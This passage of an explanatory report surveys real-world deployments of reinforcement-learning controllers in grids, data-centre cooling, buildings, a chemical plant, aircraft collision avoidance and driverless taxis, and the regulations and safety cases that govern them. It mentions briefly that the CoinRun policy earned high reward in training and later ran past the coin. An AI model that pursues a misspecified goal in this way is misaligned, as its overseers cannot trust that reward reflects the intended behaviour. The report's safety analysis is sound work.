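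The first experiments used RL and varied the reward. Training failed without a bonus for solving a case and became faster as the bonus grew. The penalties for failed attempts hardly mattered, and once the bonus was large, a flat −1 worked as well as a detailed formula. The control-centre prototype's reward also includes a penalty that is tiny next to the bonus for success. By its formula, the penalty for one bus at 1.08 is 0.01 × 0.11 / 100, or about 0.00001 points, while a solution that also lowers losses earns at least 50.

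Zhou and colleagues tried random settings in a simulator and kept about 20,000 that had solved a case, on the premise that the network would learn nothing from the failures. They then trained the network to reproduce the successful settings. They call this imitation learning, although the settings came from random trials rather than a human expert. The table shows the results on the 1,000 test cases.

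| Method | Cases not solved | Average attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 12.0 |
| RL, with some randomness in its choices | 16 | 2.9 |
| RL, always taking its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation | 21 | 1 |

The difference between 21 and 22 is too small to be meaningful, so imitation did about as well as RL, with less training and no need to tune a reward. Imitation works here because each case is a single decision. The program picks settings for one snapshot, and its choice doesn't affect the next one. RL is designed for problems where actions have later consequences, which are almost absent here.

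Random guessing, in the top row, solved more cases than either kind of network, which may be the most awkward result for both. It needed 12 simulated attempts on average. In a rough estimate, Viebahn and colleagues allow one second per power-flow calculation, so the average search would take 12 seconds of a five-minute cycle. The hardest cases would take longer than the cycle allows, and a search that stops at the first valid setting would not minimise losses, which the prototype tried to do. Still, a utility that only wanted to remove violations could get most of the benefit from a simulator and a short search.

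Guessing doesn't work when a grid can be reconfigured in too many ways. In a study of part of the Dutch grid, Viebahn and colleagues count about 600,000 ways to reconfigure three of seven substations. Checking them all at one second each would take a week. They used reinforcement learning for this task in simulation, and leave the final decision to the operator.

### Cooling Google's data centres

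Google gave its learned controller far more authority. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind introduced a program that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), written by Google and DeepMind employees, announced in August 2018 that the program now controlled the cooling directly.

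Every five minutes, Google's data centre cooling program collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, according to the trade publication Cooling Post. The program picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy a set of safety constraints. The local control system checks the chosen actions again before carrying them out. A person can also take over if an action seems too risky, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*.

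ITPro reports that Google handed over control after feedback from the staff who ran its data centres day to day, so they seem to have been comfortable with the change. This is a company's account of its own employees, but it fits a practical problem with advisory use. Someone has to read and carry out each recommendation, and a program that updates every five minutes can produce 288 a day.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports that the direct-control version improved energy use by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, and attributes the rise to additional training data. Nobody outside Google has published a check of these figures. Part of the rise could be seasonal unless Google corrected for the weather. The baseline is also unclear, so the figures do not show that the program saved less in direct control than the 40% it had saved as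 an adviser.

Sources disagree on whether the data-centre program is RL. Su and colleagues describe it as an RL algorithm, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL, because no public primary source establishes that it is more than predictive control. The cautious view is better supported. A program that predicts the effect of each action and picks the best works like model predictive control, with a neural network in place of the physical equations. It could learn to make those predictions from old records alone, without trial and error. Some RL programs also learn a model and plan with it, so the distinguishing feature would be that the program tries actions partly to learn from the results. The public descriptions of the system do not make clear whether it does this.

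Those descriptions also date from 2018, so they cannot establish what runs in Google's data centres today.

### Two commercial buildings

The evidence is better for a later project by the same companies. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, at a university campus and at a site combining a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller, BCOOLER, first rules out some actions and then usually takes the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it explores, choosing an action whose effect is uncertain in order to learn from it, which makes it RL by any ordinary definition.

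BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's existing rules at the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and it kept to the comfort limits about as often. The companies measured the savings with A/B tests, which compare the old and new controllers on the same live equipment. This is much sounder than comparing a plant with a simulation of it, although the companies were testing their own product.

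Commercial buildings are harder to cool than data centres in one respect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that their demand shifts as people come and go, and that the plant has many chillers to coordinate. The survey treats the 9% to 13% saving as the result of two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. A saving of that size should interest most building owners, so it would be useful to know whether Trane's customers went on to buy the controller. If they did not, safety is an unlikely reason, because the controller met the comfort limits as well as its predecessor did.

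Su and colleagues mention another system, which the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS launched with the Vector Institute, a research organisation. It uses RL to run heating and cooling at network sites, where cooling the equipment takes about 40% of the energy. This share limits the total savings, so if RL cut cooling energy by 10%, a site's total consumption would fall by only about 4%.

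### A chemical plant in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, makes the clearest claim of long-term closed-loop use of RL. It announced in 2022 that its RL program had run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days, adjusting the valves itself. A year later, the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the program. Yokogawa has since announced further installations.

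According to the two companies, existing automatic methods could not control this part of the plant, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The companies say that RL cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. That figure is hard to compare with the 9% and 13% from the cooling experiments, where the baseline was an automatic controller. The lack of an automatic alternative also suggests why the owner wanted the program. RL could take over a tedious job and save a lot of fuel, whereas the Darmstadt heating network already had rules that worked and cost nothing more to keep.

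A year of service is long for this field but too short to establish that a controller is safe. If a controller runs for 8,760 hours without a dangerous failure, the earlier calculation for failure-free tests shows with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every four months. The plant's owner must be relying on other safeguards, such as the operators and other protective equipment, to prevent serious accidents. The results also come from the two companies' own announcements, and both companies benefit from good publicity.

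### An optimised policy in the cockpit

ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, chooses its advice by maximising a score in a Markov decision process. Its developers wrote down the probabilities of the aircraft's movements and computed the best policy from them using *dynamic programming*, which starts at the last moment before a possible collision and works backwards. No program had to learn by trial and error, although ACAS X is sometimes taken for an example of RL.

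In an invented example, another aircraft is on a collision course. In each time step, it leaves that course with probability 0.8 if the pilot does nothing and 0.95 if the system alerts the pilot to climb. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 20 for an alert.

At the last step, an alert has an expected penalty of 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 70, and silence has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the system should alert. One step earlier, the expected penalty is 20 + 0.05 × 70 = 23.5 for an alert and 0.2 × 70 = 14 for waiting, so it should wait. The computer repeats this calculation for every combination of distance, speed and direction, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation there.

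Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published a performance standard for the airliner version in 2018. The standard shows that aviation experts accepted an optimised policy for a task where failure can kill hundreds of people, but not how many aircraft carry the system.

Several features made that easier than it would be for a typical RL policy. The model's assumptions are explicit, so an expert who thinks pilots respond more slowly than it assumes can change one number and recompute the table. The same inputs always produce the same table, whereas two RL training runs can produce quite different policies. The table does not change in service. It has few inputs and few possible outputs, so engineers can test it over a large share of the situations it covers. Finally, in an airliner, the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

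This list does not include being able to read the policy's reasons from its parameters. The version for unmanned aircraft that Katz and colleagues studied takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and nobody can look through that many numbers and see why the system recommends a climb. Experts can, however, read the model and the costs used to produce the table. This is evidence that people will accept some safety-critical policies whose parameters they cannot interpret. It also suggests that a clear record of what the policy was optimised for, and under which assumptions, can substitute for readable parameters.

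Engineers on many RL projects could copy some of these features by freezing the network's weights, restricting its outputs and publishing its reward. They cannot easily copy the exact calculation, because it needs a small number of variables and a model with known probabilities, and a national grid or a city street has neither.

### Driverless fleets

Of all the cases, driverless taxis give a learned system the most authority, because they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles this way by 2026. The crash record is for the whole system, and RL's contribution to it is not public.

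Waymo's record is too short to establish the risk of death, even for the whole system. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, and Waymo has used many versions of its software over the miles it has driven.

Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. The comparison has to use similar roads, because a taxi on city streets faces different risks from a car on a rural highway at night. It also depends on how many minor crashes human drivers leave unreported. Outsiders can check how a company handled these issues if it publishes its raw data.

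These fleets show that some regulators and passengers will accept a system built on neural networks that nobody can fully interpret. No fleet operator has tested in public whether they would accept a policy trained only by RL, without the other layers.

### Conditions that the cases share

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could make it easier to hand over control.

| Case | Time to react | Limits on actions | Who or what can take over | Likely result of a bad decision |
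|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu prototype | Minutes | Voltage settings of five plants | Operators, who probably approved each action | Equipment damage or loss of supply |
| Google's data centres | Minutes | Safety constraints, checked twice | Local control system or a person | Wasted energy, overheated computers |
| Commercial buildings | Minutes | Comfort limits | Existing Trane rules | Discomfort, wasted energy |
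| Yokogawa's chemical plant | Probably minutes | Valves in one process | Operators | Spoiled product, possibly worse |
| ACAS X in airliners | Seconds | A short list of manoeuvres | The pilot | A collision |
| Driverless taxis | Less than a second | Checks on each proposed path | Backup functions in the car | Injury or death |

Cooling systems meet all four conditions. A building warms up slowly, the equipment accepts only certain settings, the old controller is still in place, and most mistakes cause financial losses rather than deaths. This probably helps explain why the best-documented savings from RL on real equipment come from this field. The chemical plant meets most of the conditions too, although a distillation process can be dangerous if operators don't notice a fault in time.

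This pattern supports the claim that safety determines where owners adopt RL, but the rival explanation predicts much the same one. Slow processes produce plenty of data at every setting, and a controller that acts every few minutes can run on an ordinary computer. An owner who can switch back to the old rules can also measure the saving cheaply. The conditions that make RL safer therefore also make it cheaper to try, and six cases are too few to separate the two effects.

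Driverless taxis are the exception, since they have little time to react and a mistake can kill someone. Companies deployed them anyway because each car saves a driver's wage for every hour it operates, which can pay for years of testing, extra sensors and several layers of checks. A grid operator who might reduce line losses by 3.6% has much less to spend on proving that a policy is safe. Learned controllers are therefore practical in high-stakes settings only if the benefit is large enough to pay for the evidence that they are safe.

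Favourable conditions are not sufficient either, since the Darmstadt heating network met all four and its policy still did not save money.

### The projects nobody reports

These cases are all public because someone chose to announce them, and companies publicise controllers that work but seldom report the ones they switched off. Suppose 50 plants try RL, five keep it and 45 give it up. If four of the successful plants and one of the others publish their results, a reader of those five reports would conclude that RL works 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

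Early reports add to the problem because later surveys repeat them whether or not the controller is still running. Google announced direct control in 2018, for example, and Diao and colleagues described their first six weeks of data. A project that ended after two years without an announcement looks the same in the literature as one that is still running.

There is some bias in the other direction, because a manufacturer whose controller saves 10% of its energy may not want competitors to know. More RL controllers could be in regular use than the published cases suggest. But suppliers such as Yokogawa and Trane have good reason to advertise successful installations, so their customers are unlikely to have many unreported ones.

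## What regulators and standards accept

In some fields, an owner needs a regulator's approval to install a learned controller. The proof regulators ask for shows which evidence they consider essential. Their documents differ in legal force. Laws bind everyone they cover, engineering standards bind a company only when a law, contract or insurer requires them, and voluntary guidance binds nobody.

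### Approval in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve safety-related equipment before airlines in the EU can fly with it. In December 2021 it published its first guidance on machine learning that assists people. *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (EASA, 2024) extended this guidance to systems that take decisions under human oversight. The paper gives manufacturers an early view of what the agency is likely to expect. EASA cautions in the foreword that the guidance is not yet definitive, though the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects.

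The central idea is *learning assurance*. In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for a neural network. The second node of the small inverter network in the verification example subtracts 0.5 from the solar output, and no requirement would have led a programmer to write that number. EASA therefore wants evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's performance in situations not included in its training.

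*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 systems analyse information without linking it to a decision. Level 1 systems help a person decide, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. An RL policy that only advises a person falls under Level 1. A policy used in closed loop falls under Level 2 if somebody supervises it and can override it, and otherwise under Level 3.

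EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and apply to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA intends to add RL later. A plausible reason is that supervised and unsupervised programs learn from a dataset that an inspector can examine, whereas an RL program generates its own data by acting.

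The proposal is not yet law. EASA opened it to comments for three months and plans a second proposal to adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards these domain-specific requirements in September 2026. Writing them is a large job, since EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 14 numbered regulations and three wider frameworks to amend.

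### What EASA may ask of RL

EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to RL, symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). The document is a draft of non-binding guidance, so no manufacturer can yet get an RL controller approved simply by following it.

The labels on its objectives give some indication of how it treats RL. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, matches objectives from Issue 02 with their successors. Most of the new objectives for training and implementing a model have labels beginning with S or SU, presumably for supervised and unsupervised learning. Two objectives on the completeness of verification have labels beginning with SUR and SURK. If R stands for reinforcement learning, RL developers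 will have to meet the same completeness objectives as other developers, but separate objectives for training.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that developers must show that their training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative. For RL, the scenarios would presumably be the simulated situations in which the policy trains. Developers would then have to show that these situations cover all the conditions in which the policy may operate, and that errors in the simulator do not invalidate the result. The Darmstadt trial showed how little a simulator's measured errors can reveal about a policy's real performance.

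The reward needs separate scrutiny because one wrong weight in it can distort the whole policy, whereas a wrong label in supervised learning spoils only one example. In its September paper, EASA asks how developers verify that a model performs its intended function. A high reward is not enough to verify this, since the CoinRun policy earned high rewards in training and still ran past the coin later. Developers would need to write safety requirements separately from the reward and test the policy against them.

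Exploration raises few certification problems if it happens only in a simulator and stops before the policy enters service. Learning in service is much harder to approve, because the policy would keep changing after EASA examined it. EASA's guidance up to Issue 02 covers models that developers freeze before approval. An RL developer could meet that condition by switching off learning, but would give up the ability to adapt, one of RL's promised advantages.

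The evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. For large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the earlier calculation, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. According to mefby, the draft would let developers claim a *net safety benefit* if a system makes flying safer overall. EASA could then lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could help RL developers, because conventional certification does not count the accidents that a better controller prevents.

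### Explanations and pilots

EASA wants a level of explanation that suits the user and the situation, but it does not require readable parameters. The draft describes two kinds of explanation. Pilots need the right information at the right moment, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail. Opacity therefore makes approval harder but not impossible. An RL developer still has to give investigators a better explanation than an untested saliency map.

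EASA also writes that a human in the loop is not enough without training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it believes that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that AI is not mature enough for operational authority. Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also know how quickly a routine flight can become unusual. If regulators adopted this position, RL could only be used for advice in the cockpit, however good the evidence for an RL policy.

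### Integrity levels in industry

Factories and chemical plants have no equivalent of EASA that approves every controller. Their engineers rely on IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It covers *safety functions*, such as shutting off a burner before a boiler overheats. The more a plant depends on a safety function to reduce risk, the higher the safety integrity level (SIL) the function must reach. The table gives the limits for functions that operate continuously or are needed often.

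| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than one in | About |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 11,400 years |

These figures apply to random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, and the same fault appears whenever the same conditions occur, so the standard grades the methods used to develop it instead. The 2010 edition, which predates modern deep learning, marks AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. That entry concerns AI used to correct faults, and an engineer may use a method that is not recommended after justifying it, so the entry does not ban neural networks, although people sometimes cite it as a ban. The greater obstacle to using them is that many of the edition's recommended methods assume code that people wrote from a specification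 and can review.

A plant owner can often avoid having to prove a safety integrity level (SIL) for a neural network by keeping RL out of the safety function. The learned policy adjusts temperatures and flows, while an independent protection system shuts the plant down if a limit is exceeded. Engineers then assign the SIL to the protection system.

But a controller that triggers the shutdown system too often still makes accidents more likely. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the old controller triggers it once in ten years, an accident occurs about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller triggers it every month, an accident occurs about once in 83 years. IEC 61508 therefore requires engineers to assume that a controller fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, unless they develop it as a safety system.

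Newer documents address learned functions directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, groups AI by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, can assess it only with additional methods, or have no known way to assess it adequately. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that operates alongside one. Under this scheme, a neural-network policy backed by an independent shutdown system is much easier to justify than the same network acting as the shutdown system. The report contains no requirements, so a company cannot claim to comply with it.

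### Road vehicles

Car makers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. The combined rating runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The third factor, called controllability, matters a lot for RL. The same software fault can get a stricter rating in a driverless taxi, where a passenger in the back can do nothing, than in the cars on Interstate 24, whose drivers could brake if the policy chose a bad speed.

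A learned policy can also cause a crash when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, it may misjudge an unusual merge even though the sensors, computer and code all worked as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from limited performance or foreseeable misuse. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk from those they find, and gather evidence that few remain undiscovered. This approach suits the main hazards of RL much better than looking for broken parts.

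ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to specify, collect and check datasets. An RL team would have to specify and check the simulator and reward with similar care. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case from the developer and does not prescribe a particular technology. It therefore allows RL, but an assessor still has to decide whether the safety case is convincing.

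These standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them. The UN's vehicle regulations are binding in countries that apply them, and they can set limits on behaviour regardless of how the software works. UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², as in the earlier example, and the second for a delay. At a difference of 12 m/s, the car must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.35 seconds, or about 16 m. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An RL policy that passes such a test gets no penalty for being opaque, but passing covers only one kind of hazard. In their later work on broader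 rules for automated driving, UN negotiators therefore combined tests with a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and reporting from the road.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so Waymo needed no equivalent of an EASA certificate for its neural networks. It did need permits from California, because states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads.

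### Binding duties for grids

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply electricity, gas, heating or water. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as industrial machinery. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment setting these later dates had entered into force.

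It is not obvious which grid controllers count as safety components. A policy that sheds load to prevent a blackout probably does, since its purpose is to protect the grid. A policy that only reduces line losses has an economic purpose, but it could also count, because the definition in the 2024 text includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad voltage setting could damage equipment. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification* (2026) reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, including the effect of human involvement. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026.

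A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. An advisory policy might qualify, but a closed-loop policy is much less likely to because it replaces the human decision.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, and show that the system is accurate and robust. People must be able to oversee the system and interpret its output. An opaque system may not meet the interpretation requirement, but the law does not require anyone to read the network's parameters. An operator who sees a proposed voltage setting, its predicted effect and the reason a filter changed it may have enough information to interpret the output.

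For most critical infrastructure, the developer carries out the assessment without an outside certifier. Retraining can require a new assessment if it changes the system substantially, but the Act exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and included in the first assessment. An RL developer could therefore try to set limits within which the policy may keep learning, but would need to show that every policy within those limits is acceptable.

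In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards. These require grid operators to stay within operating limits, prepare for the loss of equipment and staff control rooms with certified people. NERC does not certify algorithms, so an operator could use RL if the grid still met the standards. The operator would remain responsible for any violation, which is a strong reason to keep a person in charge. NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it creates no new duties.

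### Voluntary guidance for utilities

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies abroad issued joint guidance in December 2025 on using AI in industrial control systems. They advise owners to keep human oversight and ways to fail safely, and to consider whether the task needs AI. The last point applies to the Darmstadt case, where the existing rules were already adequate.

EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, has a more specific effort called SAFERai.power. T&D World reports that it will produce a risk framework, templates for evidence and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will describe ways AI can fail, degrees of autonomy and suitable safeguards, and will sort uses into tiers. The supplier and the utility will both fill in templates, which is sensible because the supplier can describe how it trained a policy, but only the utility knows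 which old relays and unreliable sensors the policy will have to work with.

More than 25 organisations joined as founding members, including NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and many large utilities. If they use the same templates, suppliers could reuse much of their evidence across customers, which would lower the cost of adoption. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also members, and because both would gain from wider use of AI, utilities have reason to check that the tests are demanding. The initiative covers AI in general, so its value for RL will depend on whether the toolkit addresses rewards, simulators and the effects of a policy's own actions.

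### Building a safety case for a learned controller

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning, to RL and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) sets out six steps that begin with requirements, cover the simulator, the reward and cost functions, and training, and end with evaluation. The last step compares several trained policies before qualifying one, to guard against differences between training runs.

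For the street with solar panels, the main claim might be that the controller keeps the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 under specified conditions. The table shows how an engineer could support this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions of use are clear | Ranges for solar output, demand and inverter capacity | A new row of car chargers |
| The team has found the hazards | A list of dangerous commands and their causes | A hazard that nobody considered |
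| The reward agrees with the safety requirements | Tests in which saving reactive power conflicts with the voltage limit | A policy that hovers at the limit |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Comparison with measured voltages, at midnight as well as noon | Wrong values for the wires |
| The trained policy meets the requirements | Formal verification and tests on days not used in training | Retraining |
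| The filter and fallback work | Tests with a stuck voltmeter and late commands | A sensor that policy and filter share |
| The controller stays safe in service | Records of filter interventions and a procedure for changes | Alarms that nobody reviews |

If the policy and the filter both use the same voltmeter, and it sticks at 1.00, that one fault defeats both. An engineer who counts them as two layers of protection can easily overlook the shared sensor.

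*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for listing the hazards. Engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long. On the street, withholding the command at noon leaves the voltage at 1.06, above the band. If the voltage is 1.00 at midnight and the wires are unchanged, absorbing 0.6 units lowers it to 0.94, below the band. A late correction after a cloud passes leaves the voltage high for a while, and a correction that continues after sunset may pull it too low.

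*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts this analysis to RL and applies it to a drone that navigates and lands. The team divides the task into subtasks, identifies unsafe commands and the scenarios in which they cause losses, and changes the training to prevent them. Training that fixes one fault can introduce another, so the team repeats the analysis on each new policy until the remaining risk is acceptable. Each round may require new simulations and another review of hazards the team had already resolved, which makes the safety case laborious to produce.

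A safety case also has to address the opacity of learned policies. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that proposes changes of heading and altitude. The agent is rewarded for keeping aircraft apart, following the planned route and avoiding excessive commands, and its policy is fixed during the trial. The case study treats explainability as a central challenge. One candidate method measures *policy entropy*, which is low when the policy gives one action most of the probability and high when it spreads probability more evenly. With two possible turns, the entropy is 0.08 bits if their probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 1 bit if each is 50%.

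An alarm that sounds when a policy's action distribution has high entropy could help a human operator decide when to look more closely. But low entropy does not show that the action is right, because a policy can give a wrong action high probability, particularly when conditions differ from training. An engineer should therefore include the alarm in the safety case only with tests of how often it sounds before the policy makes a real mistake.

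The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. This mistake is easier to make with a neural network, because reviewers have fewer ways to spot a false claim. An independent reviewer should look for evidence against each claim, not only check that every box in the table has an entry.

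### Do the rules hold back useful controllers?

Few of the documents bind anyone today, and fewer treat RL separately.

| Document | Force | Position on RL |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance | Only the proposed Issue 03 covers it |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Left for later |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Same duties as for other AI |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Tests the car's behaviour |
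| NERC reliability standards | Mandatory | Operators answer for the result |
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Standards | Hard to apply to learned functions |
| UL 4600 | Standard | Allowed with a convincing safety case |
| SAFERai.power | Voluntary, in development | Covers AI in general |

Regulation clearly adds expense and delay. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that complying with EASA's framework could require significant investment and slow development. A manufacturer with a good RL controller also has to wait for guidance that supervised learning received years earlier. If the controller saves only a little money, even a reasonable amount of paperwork can cost more than that.

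But rules are a poor explanation for why RL is generally rare. Factory heating controllers need no approval like EASA's, yet the Darmstadt policy still failed to save money. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to grids, so they could have discouraged earlier projects only if developers anticipated them. In North America, the mandatory standards do not forbid RL in control rooms. Regulators accepted ACAS X, whose table nobody can read in full, after its developers supplied a clear model and extensive tests. These cases suggest that rules are strict mostly because evidence is missing.

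In its September paper, EASA proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. An RL program that only searches for good PID settings might benefit from this, because engineers could check the resulting controller with familiar methods. This principle does not exempt a policy that acts in flight, because nobody has time to verify each command.

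The missing evidence can still be hard to collect without approval, because experience in service is one of the best kinds. The draft Issue 03, according to mefby, allows for *shadow operations*, in which a system processes live data without controlling anything. On the solar street, the policy would receive the real voltages and record its commands while the old controller ran the inverter. Engineers could learn how the policy handles bad sensors and unusual days at no risk to residents. But they would not see how the street responds to the policy's commands, because every new voltage would result from the old controller's commands. A policy whose small mistakes build up into a serious problem could look sound in such a trial, so the owner would still need a limited closed-loop test with a filter and a fallback in place.
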